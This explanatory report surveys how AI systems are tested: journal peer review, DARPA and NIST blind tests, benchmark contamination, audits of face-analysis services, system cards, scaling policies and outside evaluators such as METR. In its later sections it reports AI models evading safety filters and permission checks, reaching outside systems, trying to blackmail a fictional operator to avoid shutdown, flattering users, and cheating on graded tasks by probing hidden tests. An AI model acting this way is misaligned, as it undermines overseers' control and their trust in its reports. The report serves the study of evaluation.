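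Companies can to some extent submit to peer review without revealing trade secrets, but secrecy makes the review less useful. The editorial cites the example of Med-PaLM, a Google language model for medical questions. *Nature* published the research on it in 2023, although Google kept the model proprietary. Readers therefore had to rely on Google's results, whereas anyone who doubted the article on R1 could download that model and test it.

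The R1 case supports *Nature*'s argument about reporting. Without the reviewers, DeepSeek might never have published a safety report or explained how it had tried to keep test questions out of the training data. The homework comparison works less well for the tests, because DeepSeek still ran and scored them, although the reviewers influenced which ones it reported.

Google never offered the first version of Med-PaLM to the general public, so unlike R1, it had no public release before peer review. Google made that decision itself, and no rule tied it to *Nature*'s decision to publish. Google posted the preprint in December 2022, and *Nature* published the article in July 2023. In April 2023, three months before the article, Google announced that selected customers would test the next version, Med-PaLM 2.

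A journal's only sanction is to refuse publication. University researchers need papers to get jobs and grants, so they have good reason to run the extra experiment a reviewer wants. A company can instead put a report on its own website, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, and lose little. The move of frontier research into companies therefore weakened reviewers' influence over what a model's builders disclose, although reviewers had never decided when a model could be released.

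No frontier model is known to have completed peer review before its release, either before the editorial or in the fifteen months since. The delay alone would deter most companies. A developer that waited for a NeurIPS decision would delay its release by about four months while competitors released their models, and a journal could take longer. The developer would then get the opinions of a few specialists who had probably not been able to examine the model closely.

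### Too many papers

In 2026 reviewers also had less time for each paper. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026), an essay on a Columbia University statistics blog, cites the "deluge of submissions" as a reason not to ban AI from reviewing altogether. But an AI tool has to judge papers by signals that stand in for scientific quality, and researchers will soon learn to produce those signals in their papers. The essay therefore argues that the makers of such tools should state which signals they use and why they expect them to indicate good work.

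## Government blind tests and academic audits of working systems

Peer reviewers judge a written account of a system, but from 1987 two US government agencies arranged tests that scored the output of AI systems. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for military research, was funding programs that turn speech into text. The National Bureau of Standards, renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988, supplied recordings the builders had not heard and, after the first rounds, scored the results itself. This was a blind test, which uses unseen data that someone other than the builder holds and scores.

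### Why DARPA wanted the tests

DARPA had long funded AI largely on trust. According to a history the agency commissioned, cited by Koch and Peterson, its programme managers in the 1980s lacked the expertise to judge the work they paid for. Researchers avoided embarrassing one another in front of a manager, and the manager might have to judge the work by which speakers looked nervous.

Speech recognition had a particularly bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared its appeal to funders with that of schemes "for turning water into gasoline". US funding for the field nearly vanished in the mid-1970s and did not recover for a decade. Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, then restarted the funding with a programme built around evaluation. Church and Hestness (2019) write in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* that no other kind of programme could have won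 US funding at the time. Koch and Peterson credit the idea to another manager, Allen Sears, and say that Wayne organised the first competition.

The scheme became known as the common task method. Every team works on the same task, with the same scoring rule, and is tested on data it has not seen. DARPA could point to falling error rates from one round to the next as evidence that its money was producing progress. Using test data from outside the laboratory also made it harder for a team to impress its funders with a carefully chosen demonstration. Some researchers resented the scheme, and one said it was "like being in first grade again".

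### How the first rounds worked

David Pallett ran the tests for the standards bureau. His *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (1987) describes a first round with two entrants, the company BBN and Carnegie Mellon University (CMU). BBN had written sentences about managing naval ships, and Texas Instruments had recorded volunteers reading them. In late February the bureau sent each team 100 of these recordings. The teams ran them through their own systems and scored the output with their own software. BBN reported its results at a DARPA meeting in March, and CMU reported about a month later.

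The recordings were new to the teams, but both teams already had the full list of sentences. Some of the grammars they used, which limit the word sequences a system will consider, had been fitted to that list.

Three people also visited each laboratory and read 30 sentences aloud. Two of them were supposed to wait for the system to recognise each sentence before reading the next, but it managed only three to five in half an hour. These live tests were the only part of the procedure in which outsiders saw the systems at work. The tests took a lot of effort, and DARPA's researchers dropped them after the second round.

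Koch and Peterson present the first round as a contest between two approaches, in which BBN's statistical system narrowly beat CMU's system of hand-written rules. The test documents suggest the match was less even, because BBN's system had trained on the voices of the four people in its test, while CMU's had to recognise speech from ten people it had not trained on, reading different sentences. The scores could not show which approach was better, although CMU was reporting results for its own statistical system by the spring of 1988.

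The bureau tightened the procedure for the round of June 1988, which Pallett (1988), in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures*, sets out. It chose 300 unused sentences from 12 speakers, gave every team the same ones, and kept further recordings back for later rounds. Eight of the 12 speakers also appeared in data meant for training systems to understand any voice, so researchers agreed on a standard training set without them. The bureau also gave the teams a common scoring program, which lines up a system's output with the correct transcript and counts the errors:

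word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the system replaced with wrong ones, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the correct transcript. If someone says "show all ships in port" and the system writes "show tall ships port", it has replaced one word and left out another, so its error rate is 2/5, or 40 percent.

Melvyn Hunt, a researcher in Ottawa, found by simulation that even this simple rule led the program to misreport the errors of very poor systems. In one case it reported that a system had left out 0.16 percent of the words when the true figure was 26.9 percent. The bias was slight for the best systems.

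NIST was scoring all the results itself by June 1990, according to *DARPA Resource Management Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and Garofolo, 1990). NIST also checked whether differences between systems were larger than chance would produce. In that round, BBN got 426 of 480 sentences right and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory got 427, which NIST treated as a tie.

### The round of February 1991

In the February 1991 round, systems had to answer questions about air travel as well as recognise speech. Texas Instruments collected the questions using the "Wizard" method, in which a hidden person does some of the work of the machine that the speaker seems to be addressing. Pallett (1991) reports the results in *Session 2*. The main set contained 145 questions that made sense on their own. NIST tested systems on transcribing these questions, answering them from a correct transcript, and answering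 them from the speech itself.

NIST sent out the material, and each team ran its own system and returned the output. The deadline was the close of business on 6 February, and NIST labelled anything that arrived after midnight as late. NIST compared the answers with its own reference answers. A committee of the DARPA programme had decided that a false answer was twice as bad as none, so NIST doubled the percentage of false answers and added the percentage of questions left unanswered. This weighted error would be 100 percent for a system that never answered and 200 percent for one that always answered wrongly.

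These are the best results of each team that entered the full test:

| Team | Kind of organisation | Right | Wrong | No answer | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRI | Non-profit institute | 96 | 11 | 38 | 41.4% |
| BBN | Company | 84 | 22 | 39 | 57.2% |
| Unisys, with BBN's speech recogniser | Companies | 77 | 20 | 48 | 60.7% |
| CMU | University | 89 | 39 | 17 | 65.5% |
| MIT Laboratory for Computer Science | University | 46 | 19 | 80 | 81.4% |

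CMU got more questions right than BBN but ranked below it, because CMU guessed more often and got more wrong. If a wrong answer had counted the same as no answer, CMU would have been second. Whoever chose the scoring rule therefore had some influence over the ranking.

The teams discussed the results at a workshop, and the proceedings published each team's results under its name. NIST treated entrants from outside DARPA's programme more gently. AT&T Bell Laboratories and INRS, a research group in Quebec, tried the test on written transcripts, and NIST left out their final scores "by mutual agreement". However, it published their numbers of right and wrong answers, from which readers could calculate the scores.

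NIST was also fairly relaxed about corrections. On a smaller set of 38 questions, each of which depended on an earlier question, BBN got 10 right. It then told NIST that a small bug had spoiled the last step, in which the system turned its interpretation into a database query. A week after the deadline, BBN sent new answers, and 26 were right. Pallett printed both results and marked the second "debugged" and late. NIST also corrected some reference answers after participants commented on them, and removed three questions from the main set because they had no answer.

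Such leniency makes sense in research, where the aim is to learn which methods work. It would be risky in a safety test, since a user would have used the faulty version. NIST also depended on the teams' honesty, because it received only their systems' output.

### What a result decided

According to Koch and Peterson, the winner of a round was supposed to get the grant, and every entrant had to share its methods. In practice, a team could lose and remain a contractor. They report that CMU did worse than BBN in the first two years. CMU was still a DARPA contractor in 1991, when one of its systems had the lowest error rate in a test of recognising unfamiliar speakers. The results affected money and reputation, and helped DARPA decide which methods to back.

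NIST's blind tests ranked systems without setting a pass mark, and no company needed a result before selling a speech product. One of AT&T's entries in 1991 was adapted from a question-answering product that was already on sale. Its makers had designed it for well-formed written English, and it struggled with the repetitions and false starts of speech. It answered 69 of the 145 questions correctly and 60 wrongly. AT&T's researchers presented this as a lesson about the task, and the result did not affect whether the product could stay on sale.

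The tests therefore met only part of the standard for an independent check before release. Outsiders chose the data and scored the output, often long before a system became a product, but a bad result could not block a system's release.

The test was independent because NIST did not enter a system of its own, not because universities took part. Universities competed on the same terms as companies, and their researchers had as much reason to want a good score. NIST's independence had limits, since DARPA, which wanted its programme to succeed, engaged it under the arrangement in Pallett (1990), *NIST-DARPA Interagency Agreement*. The contestants also helped write the rules. NIST built its scoring program partly from code by BBN, CMU, Texas Instruments and Lincoln Laboratory, and Victor Zue, whose MIT group competed in 1991, chaired the working group that outlined that year's transcription test.

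The arrangement worked equally well when more companies and foreign laboratories joined. *Benchmark Tests for the ARPA Spoken Language Program* reports that the tests of late 1993 attracted volunteers from Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. In 1998, entrants transcribed three hours of broadcast news. IBM had the lowest word error rate, at 13.5 percent, but *Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments*, NIST's account of its work, reports no statistically significant difference between IBM, a French national laboratory and Cambridge University.

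NIST's blind tests also continued after companies took over frontier research. NIST's *Benchmark Tests*, from 2008, lists series on machine translation and speaker recognition as current. NIST's *Open Speech Analytic Technologies Evaluations* began with a pilot in 2017 and added new tasks in 2020. But these tests covered particular skills, and general-purpose chatbots reached the public without first going through an equivalent test. The government institutes that now examine some frontier models were set up later.

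### From blind tests to open benchmarks

A blind test can be used only once in its original form. After a round, the organisers usually published the data so that others could use them. The Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC), which distributes language data to researchers, includes the test material from five of DARPA's early rounds in its collection *Resource Management RM1 2.0*. According to its *Technology Evaluations*, LDC still works with sponsors to publish evaluation material as soon as practicable.

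Publication let a student with no grant try a new method on the same data as BBN and see within hours whether it helped. Other fields adopted the practice, and conferences began to hold competitions without DARPA or NIST. In 1993 researchers at Bell Labs turned a NIST collection of handwriting into MNIST, which became one of the best-known benchmarks in machine learning. Koch and Peterson write that, over time, a record score became nearly a requirement for publishing at the leading conferences.

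But developers who hold the questions and answers also do the scoring, so they can run a test many times, adjust the system after each attempt, and report the best result. In the first round, Pallett forbade teams to tune their systems on the test sentences but let them use the sentences to compare methods. He warned that extensive comparison "constitutes training on test material". For the round described in *October 1989 Benchmark Tests*, NIST kept previously used sentences separate from new ones. The following year, Pallett and colleagues cautioned that some results on old test sets might reflect repeated use.

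Large language models made the problem harder to avoid, because a developer may train on the answers by accident. Developers gather training text from the same websites, papers and code collections where benchmark questions and their solutions circulate. This is a common source of the contamination that *Nature*'s reviewers asked DeepSeek about. DeepSeek could search its own training data for test questions, but outsiders can't unless the developer publishes the data.

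Hugh Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, measured the effect of contamination by writing about 1,200 new problems that matched the style and difficulty of a popular public benchmark, and keeping them private. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. The leading models showed little sign of the effect, so contamination need not mean that a model lacks the skill, but only a test on unseen problems could show whether it did.

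Even when outsiders judge the models, developers can also gain an advantage by choosing which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta privately tested 27 versions there before releasing its Llama 4 models, and could choose which scores to make public. If all 27 had been equally good and their scores had differed only by chance, the best score would still, on average, have been about two standard deviations above the true level.

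### Academic audits of products on sale

Academics have also tested products that companies were already selling. The best-known case is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research. They tested services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Any customer could use the services through an API, so the researchers did not need the companies' help.

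Almost 80 percent of the people in one existing benchmark, released by NIST, had lighter skin, so a service could do badly on darker-skinned people and still get a high score. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. They sorted the photographs by sex and by skin type, using a scale from dermatology, and compared the services' error rates across the four resulting groups.

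Microsoft's service was wrong about 6.3 percent of the faces overall. It made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men but was wrong about 20.8 percent of darker-skinned women. The gaps between these two groups were larger for IBM's and Megvii's services.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini published a follow-up, *Actionable Auditing*, in 2019. They had rerun the same photographs through the services in August 2018, after all three companies had issued new versions.

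| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not covered. Amazon's service misclassified 31.4 percent of darker-skinned women, and the service from Kairos, a smaller company, misclassified 22.5 percent. This suggests that being named in public pushed the three companies in the first audit to improve, but nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. The second audit also reused the photographs from the first, so the companies could have improved more on those faces than on others.

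The audit was independent of IBM and Megvii, but one of its two researchers worked for Microsoft at the time. It was influential, but it came after customers had begun using the services. The companies could have ignored it, since no rule required them to fix anything.

### What academics can test now

A researcher today can do much more with a frontier model than Buolamwini and Gebru could with a face-analysis service, but how much depends on how the developer released it. If the weights are public, the researcher can run a fixed copy, examine its internal workings, train it further and repeat the experiment years later. A few developers publish more than the weights. The Allen Institute for AI also releases the training data, code and checkpoints (versions saved during training) for its OLMo models. In April 2025 it added OLMoTrace, a tool that finds passages in the training data matching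 a model's answer word for word. Outsiders can search such data for contamination themselves.

Outsiders can do less with a closed model, but some developers let customers train a version of it on their own examples, which can be enough for an important finding. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The resulting model also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o did not do this.

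GPT-4o had been public for nine months when Betley and colleagues reported the problem. They could not look inside the model to find the cause, but OpenAI's own researchers could, and published an explanation in June 2025. That month, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues published a similar analysis of an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, without needing its permission.

A company can also change or withdraw a closed model mid-study, and it sets the terms of use. Safety researchers often have to do what those terms forbid, such as trying to get dangerous instructions out of a model. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2024) found that researchers feared losing their accounts or being sued. The paper asked companies to promise not to punish good-faith research. Some companies gave researchers special access to their models, but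 the companies chose who received it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and other colleagues, 2025) again called for legal protection, along with a standard way to report flaws.

US copyright law adds some uncertainty because it restricts bypassing the technical barriers that protect software. Researchers asked for an exemption to study bias and other harms in AI systems. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office advised against it, largely because it thought the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control over accounts and platforms, and the government did not grant it. The government reviews these exemptions every three years, so the next decision is due in 2027.

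## How companies test their own models before release

By the time academics can test a frontier model, its developer has usually done most of the testing and interpreted the results. Outsiders learn about these tests mainly from the model's system card.

### One model from training to release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages. Fable and Mythos are the same trained model. Fable is for general use and blocks some requests about biology and computer security, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to customers Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) ten weeks later.

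Anthropic saves checkpoints during training and tests several of them, because the trend can be as informative as the final score. It also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer a question about viruses may still know the answer, and testing the refusing version would understate what it can do. In the biological and chemical tests, experts generally used an earlier helpful-only checkpoint, and several of the automated scores came from it too. Other tests used the final version. This seems to conflict with an earlier passage in the card, which states that all the evaluations used the final version.

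The biological and chemical tests concern two levels of danger. At the first, a model could significantly help someone with basic scientific training to make a known weapon. At the second, it could replace the few leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new one. For the first level, Anthropic set marks in advance:

| Test | Result that Anthropic treats as notable | Mythos 5.1 |
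|---|---|---|
| Planning how to obtain a dangerous virus, first task | Above 0.80 | 0.81 |
| The same, second task | Above 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Questions on virology that include images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Designing virus DNA that gets past suppliers' screening | All criteria met for 10 of 10 viruses | 1 of 10 |

The model passed three of the four marks, but this didn't affect the release. Anthropic already treated its earlier models as having reached the first level and kept the same kinds of protection in place.

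No single score determines whether the model has reached the second level. Experts tried to plan attacks with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, a third gave it 0, and nobody gave it 4.

In a separate exercise, five biologists, each working with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell plans by plant-disease specialists from plans by general microbiologists. Seven of the nine participants who gave a view thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

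That exercise suggests the model can make up for much missing expertise. Anthropic still placed the model below the second level, "with some uncertainty", because it produced few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and often made mistakes that only experts would catch. The conclusion is plausible, but another group of specialists could have weighed the same evidence differently.

Anthropic also tested Mythos 5.1's hacking skills and behaviour, and monitored how its own staff used the model. In fewer than 0.01 percent of the monitored outputs, the model got round safety filters or faulty permission checks, or started other AI agents with those checks switched off. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophe from a misbehaving model as "low" instead of "very low", and attributes the change to recent incidents in hacking tests.

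Internal use can begin well before release. In the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it spent 24 hours checking the model's behaviour before making it widely available to staff on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had never done such a check before because it had been less worried about damage to its own systems.

### Who decides, and what would stop a release

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, requires the company's specialists to assess the risks and draft a report covering all its current models. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans for release can go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company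 to its public mission, only after making these decisions. However, the board and the trust must approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on other companies' models being dangerous too.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a new level of capability and adequate safeguards were not ready, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 version separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

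Under the policy, Anthropic still promises to delay development and release, but only if it has, or will soon have, a model that could automate or greatly speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or no longer believed it had a significant lead. Its reasoning about competitors may be sound, but it means that Anthropic could hold back a release one year and not the next on the same test results.

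Internal tests have nonetheless led a company to withhold a model from the public. Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Largely for that reason, Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that maintain important software, to use for defence. Neither peer review nor NIST's blind tests had ever held back an AI product in this way. But according to the card, the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the decision, so Anthropic could have released the model to the public.

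OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a model at the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, safeguards must also do this during development. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and can recommend approval, more tests or stronger protection. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, so the same company decides whether the safeguards are good enough and whether to release the model.

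In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as its foundation. In August, after an unreleased model had reached outside computer systems during a hacking test, the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began to rewrite the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### What the frameworks promise about outsiders

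All three leading American developers mention outside evaluators in their frameworks, as quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's tests will be "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate". OpenAI will work with third parties "when available and feasible". Google DeepMind includes external evaluations in its risk assessments "as appropriate". Each developer decides what is appropriate or feasible, so it could release a model without any outside test and still keep to this wording.

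Anthropic is more specific about outside review of its risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. It must get a review when a report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold. The trust must approve the reviewers, and since April 2026 it can also request a review itself.

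The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their disagreements if they leave out confidential information. But Anthropic need only send them the report within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks for their comments within 30 days. By then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer will normally have approved it. Anthropic hopes the reviewers will finish before the board and the trust consider the report, but does not yet require this.

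### What developers report about effects on society

System cards leave out a good deal. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers issued at release with 183 later sources, of which 152 were written entirely by outsiders. It covered seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the labour of people who prepare data or moderate content. A report scored 0 on a subject it did not mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with too little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the results properly.

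Developers averaged 0.72 and outsiders 2.62. The study's method accounts for part of this gap. A developer scored 0 for each subject it left out, while the outsiders' average included only evaluations that existed. In their search for outside papers, Reuel and colleagues also kept only peer-reviewed ones, but they accepted blog posts and press releases from developers. A paper entirely about bias will also naturally explain its method better than a paragraph in a release report.

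The decline over time is harder to explain away. Meta scored 3 on bias for three language models it released in 2022 and 2023, but 1 for Llama 4. Reporting on environmental costs fell across the industry after the third quarter of 2023. One employee of a commercial developer told Reuel and colleagues that companies often run such evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another thought that companies had stopped reporting environmental costs to avoid looking bad.

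Universities that built models averaged 0.77 when they reported on their own work, only a little better than companies, which averaged 0.55. The difference between developers and outsiders was larger. But outsiders cannot supply all the missing information, because only the developer knows how much energy it used or whom it paid to label data.

The study did not cover weapons or hacking, which take up much of a modern system card. Anthropic averaged only 0.51 even though its cards are long.

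### Do the results support the conclusions?

Critics' main complaint about dangerous-capability testing is that developers publish plenty of results without explaining how the results support their conclusions. When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, it reported results from four biology tests. The model did well on the first and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that o3 was close to giving novices meaningful help with biological weapons but had not reached that point, and did not say what result would have changed that conclusion. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests of dangerous knowledge but gave no human scores for comparison.

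More recent cards have attracted the same criticism. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) said Anthropic's risk judgements were ultimately a "function of vibes" and asked what score would have put the model over the second biological threshold. He thinks most of these decisions turn out well and agreed with this one, but he rejected Anthropic's conclusion that the model was still below the threshold for automating research.

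Developers can also underestimate a model's abilities by testing it badly. A model may do poorly because it lacks a tool, stops early or gets only one attempt, and users may later get around these limits. In 2024, researchers at Google's Project Zero reran some of Meta's hacking tests with better tools, and the top score on one set rose from 5 to 100 percent. Google DeepMind once raised its model's score on a test of AI research skills from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by counting several attempts instead of one.

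Even scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable. Developers long used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, to advertise new models. OpenAI ran 477 of the problems. Anthropic ran 489 for one model and all 500 for later ones. It averaged results over 5 attempts for some models and over 25 for others.

Anthropic has conceded part of the criticism. When it rewrote its policy, it acknowledged that its preset capability levels were much more ambiguous than it had expected (Anthropic, 2026). According to the Mythos Preview card, the model had reached the top of many of the objectively scored tests, so Anthropic had to rely more on noisy trends and on its own staff's impressions, which it called "inherently subjective".

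Anthropic argues in partial defence that a threshold matters less once the safeguards for it are in place. This works well for the threshold on known biological weapons, because Anthropic applies those safeguards whether or not a model has definitely reached it. It works less well for the threshold on automated research, because crossing it can oblige Anthropic to bring in outside reviewers or delay a release.

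### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had seen both test scores and testers' reservations when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later acknowledged that the update had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published a week after the update, that its standard tests had gone well. Users also seemed to like the update in A/B tests, which give a small group the new version and compare them with users of the old one. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the figures and released it. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, or excessive agreement.

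The user data were a poor guide because people often enjoy being agreed with. OpenAI had also begun to use ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, and it thinks this weakened the part of the training that had limited flattery. Users complained within days. OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions, and on 28 April it began to restore the previous version.

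The AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), a post by the researchers behind the study of company safety papers, attributes the update to competition for market share. It also cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who considers the update an honest technical mistake. OpenAI's account does not settle which explanation is right. Either way, outsiders running the company's standard tests would have seen the same good scores. The people who noticed the problem were already part of the testing process, but no rule gave their doubts enough weight to delay the release. OpenAI later promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when test scores are good.

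### What insiders can do, and a test by competitors

The main argument for internal testing is that employees have more access to the model than outsiders do. They can test it during training, when faults are easier to fix. They can also remove its safeguards, read its training data, examine its internal workings and watch how colleagues use it. The Anthropic card for Mythos 5.1 uses evidence from all of these. Employees also know how the model tends to behave, which helps them get the best performance from it, and the company does not have to send dangerous material to anyone else.

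Companies have access to their own models but do not always test them well. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model reason in steps or choosing the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of badly underestimating its models was low. METR, a non-profit evaluator, once got a score of 0.51 from a Claude model on a set of research tasks. Anthropic later reported 0.21 on those tasks but warned that the two figures were not directly comparable.

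In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Each gave the other API access with some of the usual external safeguards relaxed. They published the results on 27 August.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, mostly in invented situations that gave a model the chance to misbehave. It found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with harmful requests, including simulated ones about making drugs and planning terrorist attacks. All the models from both companies except o3 showed some sycophancy. Every model also tried, at least sometimes, to blackmail its fictional operator to avoid being shut down.

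OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user's message conflicted with them, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke false statements, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes. The ranking on this test depends on how much worse a wrong answer is considered than no answer, which DARPA's committee also had to decide in 1991.

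Each company published unflattering findings about its own models as well as its competitor's, which makes the results more credible. OpenAI cautioned that the comparisons were not exact, partly because each company knew its own models much better. Both companies took part voluntarily. The models they tested had already been on sale for between a few weeks and more than a year, and by the time the results came out, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1.

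## How outsiders test a model before release

Third-party evaluators, organisations outside the developer that test its models or examine its practices, sometimes get access before release, while the developer can still fix what they find. But the developer has to invite them, and it largely decides what they see and how long they have. Other outside testing happens after release. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, customers were already using them.

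### The main testers

Few outside organizations evaluate frontier AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular as examples of private evaluators, alongside two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

METR measures what AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) can do, from small code edits to whole research projects. It now also studies whether agents might do things nobody intended, and whether anyone would notice. Most of METR's funding comes from donations by foundations and individuals. The UK institute also donates, and a contract with the European Union's AI Office provides a little more. METR takes no money from AI companies or employees of frontier developers, but it accepts a large amount of free use of the companies' models, which a developer could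 withdraw.

Apollo Research, based in London, looks mainly for scheming, in which a model hides what it is doing to pursue aims its developer did not intend. SecureBio focuses on biological risks, such as the risk that a model could help someone make a dangerous virus. Both started with philanthropic grants.

The British government funds the AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the name changed, lists four subjects for the institute's tests: misuse for chemical, biological or computer attacks, effects on people and society, agents that act with little human oversight, and the strength of a model's safeguards. CAISI belongs to NIST, the agency that ran DARPA's speech tests, and focuses on national security risks.

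METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023. Twelve were partnerships with OpenAI or Anthropic. METR did the other three, on models from DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, after the models' release and without company involvement.

### One evaluation from start to finish

An outside evaluation begins when a developer decides to have one. At OpenAI, for example, the internal safety group can ask for outside tests as part of a closer investigation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI a score of 25 percent for its commitment to having outsiders repeat its evaluations.

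OpenAI invited METR to test GPT-5.6 Sol, its main new model of summer 2026, under a standard non-disclosure agreement (METR, 2026). OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint through an API, along with a "railfree" version that apparently lacked the usual guardrails. METR could also read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. OpenAI also provided updated answers to METR's risk questionnaire and a guide to setting up Codex, its software for coding agents.

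METR gave Sol a set of software tasks to estimate its time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written like this:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

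The estimate for Sol was unreliable because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it used its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
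|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The estimate varied more than twentyfold depending on the rule. Excluding attempts that involved cheating also removed all the data for several long tasks, which best show where a model starts to fail. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

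METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached the Critical level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It made this judgement itself, but based it on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI, Sol's developer, had shared. METR's published conclusion covered only the Critical level. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) goes further and places Sol below High, the lower of the framework's two levels.

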